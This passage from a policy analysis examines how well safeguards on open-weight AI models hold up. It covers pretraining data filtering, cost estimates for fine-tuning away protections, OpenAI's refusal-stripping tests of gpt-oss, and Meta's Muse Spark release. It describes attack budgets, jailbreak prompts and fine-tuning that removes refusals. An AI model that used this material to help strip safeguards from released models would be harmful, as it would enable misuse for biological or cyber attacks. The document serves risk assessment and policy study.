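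The percentage needs some unpacking. A summary of *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* gives the raw scores as 33.7% before filtering and 30.8% after. If guessing gives 25%, the model's margin over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which is a third:

$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33$$

By the same calculation, the weak filter in the EleutherAI study removed 50% of the margin with the options shown and 84% with them hidden. The two teams used different tests, models and filters, so these results don't show that either filter is better. The "33%" reduction is a drop of about three percentage points. It comes from comparing models as they came out of training, so it supports the claim that filtering reduces knowledge, but not that the reduction survives tampering.

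*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a method that removes individual tokens, whereas the earlier studies removed whole documents. It reports that token filtering gives a better trade-off than document filtering, works better as models get larger, and withstands adversarial fine-tuning. It also calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because the classifier finds text related to a dangerous subject, which isn't necessarily the text that gives a model a dangerous ability. It advises against using filtering as the only safeguard.

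Evidence from models trained on biological data is less encouraging. Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on the genomes of many species to predict DNA sequences, much as a language model predicts words. Its developers left dangerous pathogens out of the training data. Scale, a company that supplies data and tests for AI, worked with Princeton, SecureBio and others and reported that harmful knowledge may persist in the model despite the filtering, and that people can recover it with common techniques. Related genomes presumably teach the model much of what the missing ones would have. This result may not carry over to language models.

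### How the institutions presented the result

The three institutions described the same experiment with different degrees of caution. The title of the University of Oxford's press release, *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, overstates the evidence, because the researchers tested the models on biology questions, not on dangerous tasks. In the release, Stephen Casper of the UK AI Security Institute, who led the work with O'Brien, says the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. But the models' scores did rise with further training, as EleutherAI reported.

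The release also links filtering to wider access. Casper says it can help developers "balance safety and innovation in open-source AI". Yarin Gal, the senior author, says the remaining challenge is to build "models that we can distribute to all without raising risks of misuse", and calls the study a significant stride in that direction. Both present the technique as a way to make publication acceptable, as the inventors of TAR had a year earlier, though neither proposes publishing any particular model.

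The UK AI Security Institute wrote that filtering can be "over 10x more effective" than safeguards trained into a finished model when an attacker fine-tunes the model. The factor of ten compares how much fine-tuning the defences survived, and the experiment can't show that a filtered model is ten times safer. The institute's technical staff also rated filtering and full-access audits as the two most important techniques for open-weight models. They described these ratings as best guesses and said that no current method gives a hard guarantee.

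Casper repeated the comparison in his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, saying that removing hazardous biology from the training data works "very well, compared to lots of baselines". That summarizes the experiment fairly, but the baselines were very weak, so a competent person might still be able to defeat a safeguard that performs much better than they did.

By March 2026 the result had reached policy readers. *The Open-Weight Problem* puts filtering first among its promising directions and reports that the filtered models performed near random chance. A companion piece, *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, sets out what the United States could do if open-weight models from China posed an unacceptable biological risk. It describes the ideal outcome as safeguards so robust that the government needs none of these measures. A policymaker who shared this view and believed that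 filtering was already robust would have a reason not to restrict the release of open weights.

### O'Brien's second thoughts

In autumn 2026 O'Brien wrote that he was somewhat worried that the paper had painted a "too rosy" picture. He thought the findings still held. But he had written the paper to show what filtering could do, and thought he should have stressed that it was insufficient for open-weight models. Attackers can still fine-tune a filtered model on relevant data, or put the data in the prompt. He feared companies were treating filtering as a robust solution.

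O'Brien singled out one argument in the 2025 paper that he had got wrong. According to a footnote, a model probably adds little if an attacker can give it a search tool, because the attacker could use the same tool without the model. O'Brien now thinks this reflected the chatbots of summer 2025. He already knows how to write code, but AI agents still help him a great deal by running his experiments around the clock. Similarly, someone who has the relevant papers could still benefit from a model that can read them, plan work and carry out parts of it.

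This makes the open-book result more important than it seemed in 2025, when a reader could treat it as a gap in coverage that made little practical difference. If a capable model helps mainly through its reasoning and persistence, and not through facts it has memorised, then filtering removes the less important source of help. O'Brien wants developers of open-weight models to invest in techniques that stop a model from learning dangerous material later or reasoning about it when it appears in the prompt. He thinks the science is very hard and that companies have barely begun to invest in it.

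He also planned to write about the episode as a case study in how to keep well-intentioned safety research from doing more harm than good. He did not claim that his paper had caused a release, and he still thought it had disclosed these risks and called for action on them.

Some people who replied were less worried. One had seen little about filtering from developers of open-weight models and asked which companies were treating it as robust. Another argued that companies which advertise filtering tend to publish weak models under the same name as their strong ones, so the published models lack the dangerous abilities that could spread. O'Brien disagreed and pointed to Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which he considered too capable to dismiss. A third had been pessimistic about filtering but had become more optimistic.

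Filtering also has a political appeal that doesn't depend on tamper resistance. At a parliamentary hearing with the AI Security Institute in October 2026, the British MP Sarah Edwards questioned why developers need to train models on everything when a public service might want a model only for specific tasks. Such a narrow model would have fewer dangerous abilities, but also fewer useful ones. The filtered models in the study, by contrast, keep nearly everything except one subject.

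### A price for undoing the filter

A rough estimate from July 2026 puts the cost of the 10,000-step attack at about $200. It also raises the question of how much a safeguard would have to cost an attacker today to remain a barrier for three years.

The $200 estimate is plausible. The attack ran for about 17 hours on two high-end chips, or 34 chip-hours, so $200 works out to a rental price of just under $6 per chip-hour.

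The estimate then allows for falling prices. If the cost of undoing a safeguard falls by a factor of r each year, and the developer wants to keep the cost above a budget B for t years, the cost today must be at least

$$C_{\text{today}} = B \cdot r^{\,t}$$

The estimate uses two values for r. Computing hardware has been getting about 1.4 times cheaper each year for the same performance. Better training methods have also cut the amount of computing needed for a given result by about three times a year, and the two together give 4.2. For an attacker with $10,000 and a target of three years:

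- at 1.4 times a year, the safeguard must cost about $27,000 to undo today;
- at 4.2 times a year, it must cost about $740,000.

The filter in the 2025 study would have to be about 137 times more expensive to undo in the first case and about 3,700 times in the second. Both figures are for a model with 7 billion parameters, and the largest open-weight models are much bigger. The estimate extends the cost to other sizes with a power law:

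$$C = C_0 \left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{k}$$

C₀ is the cost of undoing the safeguard on a model with N₀ parameters, here 7 billion, and N is the size of the new model. The exponent k describes how resistance changes with size. If k is 1, a model ten times larger costs ten times more to tamper with. If k is 0.5, it costs only about three times more. Rearranging the formula gives the smallest k that would protect a model for the three years:

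| Cost to undo at 7 billion parameters | 70 billion, costs fall 1.4× | 70 billion, costs fall 4.2× | 700 billion, costs fall 1.4× | 700 billion, costs fall 4.2× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| $1,000 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| $10,000 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

With a starting figure of $200, k must be above 1 in every case, so resistance would have to grow faster than model size. The required k is close to 1 for a model with 700 billion parameters if costs fall at the slower rate, but well above 1 for a 70-billion-parameter model at either rate.

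### How far to trust the estimate

Nobody has measured k, and the estimate's author knew of no published measurements of how tamper resistance changes with model size for any kind of safeguard. EleutherAI and Geodesic Research had wanted to study how filtering scales but lacked the computing power.

There is reason to expect k to be near 1. The computation needed for each fine-tuning step grows roughly in proportion to the model's size, so k would be about 1 if the number of steps stayed the same. For the many large models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the number in use matters more than the total. The disagreement is therefore about the number of steps. Larger models learn more from each example, so they would need fewer steps. They are also better at inferring missing information. When the 2025 paper came out, one critic objected that a clever enough model could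 work out the filtered knowledge from the chemistry and biology it still had, and that preventing this would mean damaging its general reasoning. A larger model may also learn more from the few dangerous documents that slip through the filter.

The best evidence on the other side is the finding in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that filtering works better at larger scale, which weakens the case for assuming that filters fail on large models. But a filter that leaves a larger gap in knowledge before an attack isn't necessarily harder to reverse, and k describes only the difficulty of reversal. Settling the question would require running the same attack on filtered models of several sizes until the knowledge returned in each.

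The starting figure of $200 is also uncertain, and could be too low or too high. It is the price of the longest attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran, which did not bring the filtered models up to the unfiltered level, so fully undoing the filter with their method must cost more. But they warn that other methods could well work better than theirs, so a more skilful attacker might pay less.

The $200 also covers only computing. If suitable data costs tens of thousands of dollars, as the researchers suggested it might, the data alone would exceed the $10,000 budget in the calculation, and cheaper chips wouldn't reduce that cost. This is the most important argument for filtering, but once somebody has assembled the data, other people can copy it, and AI agents that can search and sort scientific papers reduce the work of assembling it.

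The faster rate of price decline is probably too high for this purpose. The threefold yearly gain comes from better ways of training a model to a given standard, but someone attacking a published model has to work with its existing design and weights, so only some of those improvements would help them. A figure between $27,000 and $740,000 therefore seems more reasonable than $740,000 itself, although the same progress may also bring better models with no safeguard.

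The cost of training an equivalent model sets an upper limit on all of these figures. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 15,600 chip-hours to train each model, roughly 460 times as many as for the attack. At the same hourly price, that comes to a little over $90,000. Even a perfect safeguard on their small model therefore could not have met the $740,000 target, and if training costs fell by a factor of 4.2 a year, it would stop an attacker with $10,000 for only about a year and a half. The limit is much higher for larger models. Evo 2 cost an estimated $10 million to train, and that cost would take almost five years to fall below $10,000 at the faster rate and about twenty at the slower one.

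The $10,000 threshold may not distinguish the attackers who matter from those who don't, because anyone able to pay for making and using a biological weapon probably wouldn't be deterred by that sum, a caveat included in the estimate. The threshold also treats each attacker as paying separately, but one group could pay to alter a model and then share it. The cost therefore has to deter the best-funded group willing to do so.

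The estimate also assumes that AI agents will take over the engineering, so a lack of expertise will stop few attackers. Filtering doesn't slow that change, because it leaves a model's programming and research abilities intact. If a filter removed virology from Heron's training data, the model could still help an attacker find virology papers, prepare them as training data and fine-tune a copy of itself on them.

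A release rule could still give filtering some credit. A filtered model is safer when its user has no data and no plan to tamper with it, and ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to bring the knowledge back. To justify publishing a model as capable as Heron, though, the developer would have to test it with the relevant papers in the prompt and with the tools that people will attach to it. The fine-tuning attack would also have to be repeated on a model of Heron's size, since the published figure of 10,000 steps comes only from a model that could barely answer half of the original test.

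## OpenAI's gpt-oss: release justified by testing without safeguards

OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, the same month that O'Brien and colleagues published their filtering study. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers removed the model's safeguards and measured what it could do without them.

### From announcement to release

On 31 March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would publish an open-weight reasoning model within months. Reuters' *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months* (2025) reported that it would be OpenAI's first open-weight language model since GPT-2. OpenAI first aimed for June, but Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* reported that Altman postponed the launch because of "something unexpected and quite amazing".

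He postponed it again on 11 July, a week before the new date, this time to run more safety tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Gizmodo quotes his explanation that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". His colleague Johannes Heidecke had already said publicly that OpenAI was studying how outsiders might fine-tune the model maliciously and would not release a model that might pose catastrophic risks, The Decoder reported.

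OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes on 5 August, for anyone to download. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that this model performs close to o4-mini, one of the company's closed models, in reasoning and coding, and nearly as well as the stronger o3 on questions about health.

Safety tests were just one part of the decision to release gpt-oss. OpenAI wrote only that its safety findings "contributed to" the release. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, wrote that OpenAI had "caved under various pressures". Aleksa Gordic, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told Fortune (2025) that companies in this position try to be useful to the public without giving away the secrets their business depends on.

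### What OpenAI tested

Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. OpenAI objected that determined people will alter a released model, so its researchers assumed the refusals would disappear and made an altered version themselves.

The researchers judged it against OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous abilities. A model counts as "High" in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. They tested biology and hacking but left out the third category, AI self-improvement, because they thought a little more training would add hardly anything there.

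OpenAI assumed a skilled attacker with good data and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but without the means to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. That budget is far larger than the $200 cost of the attack on the filtered models. The original training of gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours, which would cost about $12 million at the same price of just under $6 an hour. The attacker could therefore spend a sizeable fraction of the original training cost.

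The researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing. Refusals fell to nearly zero and the model kept its general ability. They then trained one version to do as well as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking competitions. OpenAI kept both versions private.

OpenAI compared the results with o3, which it had judged to be below High, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It relied more on the comparison with open-weight models than in earlier releases, because it could do so little about misuse once the weights were public.

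### The scores

OpenAI used four main tests in biology. The expert marks in the table come from people with doctorates and laboratory experience.

| Test | Expert mark | Altered gpt-oss against experts | Altered gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on biological threats | about 20% | above | below |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | below | one point above |
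| Errors in published laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 54% | below | below |
| Errors in unpublished procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | below | below |

The case for rating gpt-oss below High in biology depended heavily on two tests of one skill, finding the mistake in a failed experiment. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, notes that o3 had already passed the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. o3 also fell short on TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI added during the study. For the test of unwritten knowledge, OpenAI also had a lower expert baseline of 63%, which every model beat.

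SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran further tests with OpenAI. On average the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

Extra training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. On professional-level competition puzzles, the altered model came within three percentage points of o3, but its gain over the ordinary gpt-oss was within the margin of error. No model completed an attack on a simulated network unaided. The study suggests that some succeeded with hints, while the model card reports that none did, perhaps because the study used a slightly earlier version of gpt-oss. The researchers blamed most failures on general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach, rather than on a lack of hacking knowledge.

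### The part played by filtered data

OpenAI had also filtered the training data for gpt-oss. It reused a filter from GPT-4o that targets chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material, and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets.

To test whether reducing the biology data had worked, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which matches it on general tests and whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in the same way. They trained both models to stop refusing, and the two scored about the same in biology. The researchers concluded that the reduction had no substantial effect.

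That result appears to count against filtering, but it comes from a much weaker test than the one O'Brien and colleagues ran. OpenAI compared two different products, and the difference it cites is that some datasets were halved, which still leaves a model plenty of biology to learn from. OpenAI found the result somewhat reassuring, because if more biology text had given o4-mini no advantage, an attacker might not gain much by training gpt-oss on more of it. But OpenAI's researchers didn't try adding the filtered documents back, and they list this among the steps that might have raised the scores.

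The researchers attacked the filtered model, so the resulting scores already included whatever protection the filter gave. OpenAI could therefore argue for release without separately claiming that this protection would last.

### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as urgent. The review led to TroubleshootingBench and extra training material on laboratory errors.

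METR made 17 of the recommendations. METR considers that OpenAI carried out five of its six urgent ones and part of the sixth, which was to set out clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it didn't give METR the thresholds or the reasoning behind them. Readers outside the company can see that the altered model scored below o3 on most tests, but not how close either model came to High.

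In its review, METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, needed OpenAI's approval to publish, and removed a reference to an early draft at the company's request, though it says its conclusions didn't change. The transcripts it saw beforehand came from an altered o4-mini, not from gpt-oss. METR also did not consider whether OpenAI should release the weights, so its review supports the design of the test more than the decision to release them.

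### Why OpenAI needed no claim of tamper resistance

Let θ stand for the released weights, as in the formulas for TAR, and A for any alteration within the attacker's means. If C is a model's ability in biology or hacking and H is the High threshold, OpenAI's main condition was roughly:

$$\max_{A}\; C\big(A(\theta)\big) < H$$

OpenAI's condition for release is that the most capable version an attacker could make must stay below High. A claim of tamper resistance holds only if the gap between C(A(θ)) and C(θ) stays small, but OpenAI's condition sets no limit on that gap. The refusal training in gpt-oss failed completely under attack, and OpenAI still published the model because it judged that the altered version was not dangerous enough to withhold.

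The release of gpt-oss contrasts with the argument that safeguards widen access. OpenAI did not need a technique that seemed to remove a dangerous ability in order to release the model, and the model's coding and reasoning abilities spread anyway. Testing was not the only consideration, since OpenAI describes its final judgement of risk as "a holistic process" that also takes in threat models and available safeguards. But OpenAI does not include a durable safeguard among its reasons for the release.

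A more capable model would not pass so easily. If Heron's developer ran OpenAI's test on the original version, the model's knowledge of virology would raise its scores and the developer would keep the weights private. The developer could then retrain Heron without the virology documents and test it again. Heron would pass only if it stayed below High after an attack costing millions of dollars, even when it could use a browser to find the missing papers. In this case the developer does need a tamper-resistant safeguard, but would judge it by the model's abilities after the attack rather than by a count of training steps.

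OpenAI's researchers wrote that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued, and that releasing them safely would then probably require new approaches, such as TAR. OpenAI was already treating one of its closed models, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology in July 2025, before it released gpt-oss. A year later, its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put all three models in that closed family, including the cheapest, at High in both biology and hacking. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at Critical, the level above, for the first time.

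The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. If so, some open models may already have reached High capability in biology. Their developers could not honestly use OpenAI's argument for gpt-oss without a lasting safeguard.

### Could an attacker get more out of the model?

A company that wants to publish a model has little incentive to find out how dangerous it could be made, and a half-hearted attack makes any model look safe. OpenAI argues that it used its own best training methods, which few attackers could match. Its researchers also tried several other ways to raise the model's hacking scores, and none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. That might deter someone trying to break into a live system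 unnoticed, but not someone searching public code for flaws.

OpenAI acknowledged that its datasets were small and that the tools it gave the model were basic. It also had not tried dividing the work among several agents, which had given other researchers better hacking results. The model card therefore describes the hacking scores as probable lower bounds.

METR raises a harder case, in which a biology start-up with more money than OpenAI's imagined attacker retrains gpt-oss for legitimate work and publishes the result, and someone else misuses it. The attacker's own budget would then matter much less, because a richer organisation would already have paid for the training. METR's review did not cover this case.

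Even so, OpenAI's attack was much stronger than any tested in the TAR paper. An outside team with a similar budget could determine how much OpenAI missed, but the smaller academic groups that broke TAR couldn't afford to.

### The creeping baseline

OpenAI argued, second, that gpt-oss would add little to what people could already download. Its researchers compared the scores of an altered gpt-oss with those of rival open models. They did not fine-tune the rivals or give most of them a browser, so the comparison probably exaggerated the altered model's lead, which worked against OpenAI's argument.

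The trouble is that each release changes the comparison for the next. Suppose High is 100 on some scale, the best open model is at 60, and every developer considers a gain of five points too small to matter. Eight releases later an open model reaches 100, and no developer along the way has done anything that looked significant. In symbols, if developers accept a gain of d each time, then after n releases

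$$C_n = C_0 + n\,d$$

where C₀ is the ability of the best open model at the start.

The baseline changed even during OpenAI's own study. At first the researchers compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better. When Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, OpenAI added them to the comparison, found them competitive with the altered gpt-oss, and concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance the frontier. That conclusion would have been harder to support a few weeks earlier. Developers who test less, a complaint Özcan and colleagues made about DeepSeek and Alibaba, can therefore make release easier for those who test more. Including closed models in the comparison, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro, can raise the baseline further.

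OpenAI's researchers warned that a series of releases could push open models to High or Critical "even without any clear step change improvements". They advised developers to consider absolute risk as well, which in the formula means keeping H fixed however high Cₙ climbs. This is the right answer, but it works only if the developer doesn't move H, and outsiders can't check that while the thresholds are secret. METR's complaint about the missing criteria is therefore more serious than it first looks.

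### Tools that arrive after release

OpenAI tested gpt-oss with the tools of mid-2025. The weights have not changed since, but people can connect them to better software for planning, browsing and dividing up work. This matters most for hacking, where the model failed largely because it managed time poorly and used tools clumsily, faults that better software might partly correct. OpenAI acknowledged that better tools could raise the scores. It called for investment in society's defences against biological and computer attacks, as well as research on safeguards.

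A developer could allow for this by leaving a margin below H, just as the cost estimate for filtering allowed for three years of falling prices. OpenAI published no such margin. By late 2026, gpt-oss was probably less worrying than newer open models, which an attacker would be more likely to choose, but that resulted from other releases, and the 2025 test did not show it.

### OpenAI's later open-weight models

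OpenAI has published at least two more sets of weights, both for narrow tasks. In October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, which the *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes as a version of gpt-oss trained to label content according to a policy the user supplies. OpenAI presented it as an open version of a safety tool it used internally. The gpt-oss weights were already public, so anyone hoping to misuse the new model already had access to the one it was based on.

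The second was Privacy Filter, a small model that finds names, account numbers and other personal details in text. OpenAI released it on 22 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). The Decoder explains that the model labels text but can't generate it. It is therefore of little use to someone planning an attack. OpenAI said it wanted to give developers practical tools for building with AI safely.

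Neither model expanded what people could do with open weights the way gpt-oss had. OpenAI lists no open-weight model among its main releases between July and early November 2026, though it launched several closed models in that period. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI has not yet run its worst-case test on a general-purpose model strong enough to fail it.

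## Meta's Muse Spark: closed in April 2026, open in October

Meta had a harder time applying OpenAI's argument for releasing gpt-oss to Muse Spark, because Meta's own assessment was that the model probably reached high risk in chemistry and biology before safeguards. Meta still published the weights of a later version six months after the launch.

### From closed to open in six months

Meta had published the weights of its earlier Llama models, but when it launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, nobody outside the company could download it. People could use the model on Meta's website and in its app, and a few selected users got API access. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* called it Meta's first AI model without open weights. It was also much stronger than any model Meta had released openly. It scored 52 on an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial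 Analysis, compared with 18 for Llama 4 Maverick a year earlier.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said the company had "plans to open-source future versions", and Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's launch post expressed the same hope. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), an account of the model's safety work from the same day, gives no reason for keeping this version private.

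In July Meta opened an API for Muse Spark 1.1 to outside developers. On 10 August it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model. Meta had trained Glimmer by distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, in this case Muse Spark. In the model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Meta rates the model's chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that Meta also promised to publish the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks.

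Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October and announced it in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The model has 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time, and Meta built it for programming and for long tasks that it does largely on its own. It can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. In the announcement, Meta did not explain the delay. Meta also kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed.

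### How Meta rated the hosted model

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets out the company's release rule. Meta first rates a model's risk without safeguards as moderate or lower, high, or critical. The risk is high if deploying the model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by helping a small group with little skill succeed at complex chemical or biological work. Meta then adds safeguards and judges the remaining risk.

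Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, concluded that Muse Spark probably reached the "high" risk level in chemistry and biology before safeguards. The model answered 88.4% of the biology questions in WMDP correctly, compared with 43% for the unfiltered model in the 2025 filtering study. It also scored 87.3% on ProtocolQA, the laboratory test on which the altered gpt-oss stayed below 54%. The two companies may have posed the ProtocolQA questions in different forms, so the gap between the models could be smaller than it looks. Meta lists data filtering among its protections without describing what it removed, but Muse Spark still had extensive knowledge of biology.

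Meta rated the residual risk as moderate or lower. It relied on training and systems that made the model refuse dangerous requests, ways to detect and deter people who kept trying, and long-term monitoring of suspicious users. With these in place, Muse Spark refused or safely answered 98% of the requests in BioTIER, a test of dangerous biology questions. Meta measured this on the deployed system, not on the model alone, and limited its conclusion to use within its own assistant, Meta AI.

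The July version solved 92.9% of the puzzles in a common hacking test, up from 65.4% for the April version, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). Although it solved only 0.5% of more realistic attack scenarios, compared with 26% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Meta could no longer rule out a high rating.

| | Muse Spark, April | Muse Spark 1.1, July | Muse Spark Open, October |
|---|---|---|---|
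| Main form of access | Meta's website and app | Website, app and API | Download |
| Chemistry and biology before safeguards | Probably high | High | Not in the announcement |
| Hacking before safeguards | Moderate or lower | High not ruled out | Not in the announcement |
| After safeguards | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | Met Meta's thresholds for release |

### Why the rating doesn't carry over to a download

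Suppose the developer of the hypothetical Heron offers it through an API. Heron refuses 98% of dangerous requests, a filter stops nine in ten of the answers that get past the refusals, and the developer bans an account after ten suspicious attempts. If p is the chance that a single request gets a dangerous answer and n is the number of attempts, the chance of getting at least one such answer is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

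Through the API, p is 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.002, and n is 10, so P is about 2%. Someone who downloads the same weights faces no filter and no ban, so p is 0.02 and P is about 98% after 200 attempts. If they fine-tune Heron until it stops refusing, p is close to 1 and one attempt will probably succeed.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but a model that refuses one wording often refuses similar ones. A banned user can also open another account. Even so, the same model can pose a small risk when offered through a service and a large one as a download, because much of the protection comes from the service.

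According to Meta's reports, before the April launch outside testers found a handful of ways to prompt Muse Spark into giving forbidden answers. Meta blocked most of them in Meta AI, but such fixes don't apply to downloaded copies of the model.

Muse Spark also complied with 26% of the harmful tasks in AgentHarm, a test of misuse by models that use tools. Meta treated its tests of this kind mainly as a baseline for the future, because most of the attacks required outside tools that users couldn't connect to Meta AI at the time. The July API let developers connect tools, so Meta reassessed the model for that use and added safeguards designed for the API. Someone who downloads the weights can connect any tools they like.

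### What Meta's framework requires for open weights

Meta recognises most of this in its framework. When it tests the safeguards of a hosted model, it considers attackers who send clever prompts through an API. For open weights, it commits to considering people who can change the model's behaviour through continued training as well. It also commits to training the model in the dangerous subject before release to find the upper limit of its ability, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Meta gives a move from closed to open as an example of a change after which the safety report should be updated promptly.

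These are demanding conditions if Meta applies them strictly. Its example of an acceptable biology safeguard is a model that refuses or safely answers at least 80% of BioTIER requests, and at least 40% under each of a typical set of attacks. Those figures could suit a hosted service, where other safeguards block some of the unsafe answers. But fine-tuning reduced gpt-oss's refusals to nearly zero, so an open model with ordinary refusal training would probably fail the 40% condition if fine-tuning were one of the attacks. Meta doesn't specify in the example whether it is.

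Meta also requires extra protection against theft and tampering for the weights of a high-risk model. This protection would serve little purpose if Meta then published the weights without safeguards that are hard to remove.

In the first version of Meta's framework, from February 2025, the heading for a high rating was "Do not release". In April 2026, the day before the launch, Meta replaced it with "Deploy with mitigations", on condition that tested safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Evidence that a safeguard works can now move a high-risk model towards release, which is a clear case of the second premise in the argument about wider access. The new wording applies to both open and closed releases.

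However, the change log doesn't show that the old rule would have stopped Muse Spark, because Meta also made the high rating easier to reach. It changed the main standard from whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe to whether it would "substantially contribute to" one. A model that Meta rates as high today might have received a lower rating in 2025.

### What changed by October

Meta justifies the release on safety grounds. It says that it gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because of the particular risks of open weights, and that the model met the thresholds of a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". Meta doesn't explain in the announcement how this framework relates to the one from April, so the April rules are only a guide to how it reached the decision.

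According to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by the Meta team that works on the PyTorch training software, the extra training was meant to make the August version of Muse Spark more robust against misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails". This addresses one difference between a hosted model and a downloaded one, which is that the download lacks filters. People who run the model exactly as Meta published it should find it harder to misuse.

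A model that resists attacks that use prompts may still be vulnerable to fine-tuning. Between April and July, Meta greatly reduced the success of these prompt attacks. In one test of harmful requests, the success rate fell from 25.2% for the first Muse Spark to 0.5% for version 1.1. The attacks didn't change the weights, so the improvement doesn't show how the model would behave after further training. In its October announcement, Meta writes of "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". The announcement doesn't mention a fine-tuning test, but it refers readers to the model card for detailed results.

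Meta also released the weights before its full evaluation report, which it promised "soon". Its April report was dated 20 days after that month's launch, but a late report matters less when the developer can still withdraw the model.

Meta rated versions 1.0 and 1.1 as high or probably high in chemistry and biology, and further safety training usually leaves a model's knowledge in place. If Muse Spark Open is still high without safeguards, the April rules would allow its release only if the safeguards in its weights held up against people who continue to train it. Meta would then be relying on tamper resistance, though it doesn't use the term in the announcement. It would need strong evidence that the safeguards hold up, because TAR and similar defences did badly when other researchers tested them.

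Meta might instead have found that the model rates below high even after training in the dangerous subjects, as OpenAI argued for gpt-oss. This seems less likely for a successor to two models with high ratings, though a change in the thresholds or the training data could explain it. Measuring how well the model does in biology and hacking once it has stopped refusing, and how often it still refuses after fine-tuning, would largely settle the question.

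Another possible defence is that Muse Spark Open adds little to what people could already download. Meta had some evidence for this in April, when it tested models on the practical obstacles to carrying out a chemical or biological attack. One of three unnamed open models came close to Muse Spark. It scored lower on chemical threats (53.3 to 66.7), higher on biological ones (56.3 to 50.0), and the same on carrying out an operation. The other two open models did much worse on most of these tests.

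Meta doesn't make this argument in the announcement, and its April framework leaves less room for it than OpenAI's reasoning did. Meta chose which catastrophes to try to prevent by asking what people could do without any general-purpose AI, so as the framework is written, a rival's dangerous model doesn't raise the baseline.

### Fine-tuning tools on the first day

Developers could fine-tune Muse Spark Open on the day of its release with TorchTitan, free software for training large models, and Meta recommended TorchTitan to them. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that the licence also allows people to train their own variants and distil smaller models from it.

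This makes continued training part of the model's ordinary use. A company that adapts Muse Spark Open to its own software could accidentally weaken the model's refusals, much as harmless fine-tuning undid circuit breaking in the filtering study, and then release the weakened model to customers.

Deliberate tampering may not cost much either. Transformer's *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction*, an opinion article from 2024, cites a study in which researchers removed Llama 2's safety training for $200. Muse Spark Open is far larger, but it uses only 42 billion parameters at a time, about six times as many as the models in the filtering study. If computing cost rises in proportion, the 10,000-step attack from that study would cost roughly $1,200 instead of $200. The real cost would be higher, because the attacker needs enough chips to hold and train a model with 816 billion parameters,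 but still small compared with the budget OpenAI assumed for someone attacking gpt-oss.

### Competition as the rival explanation

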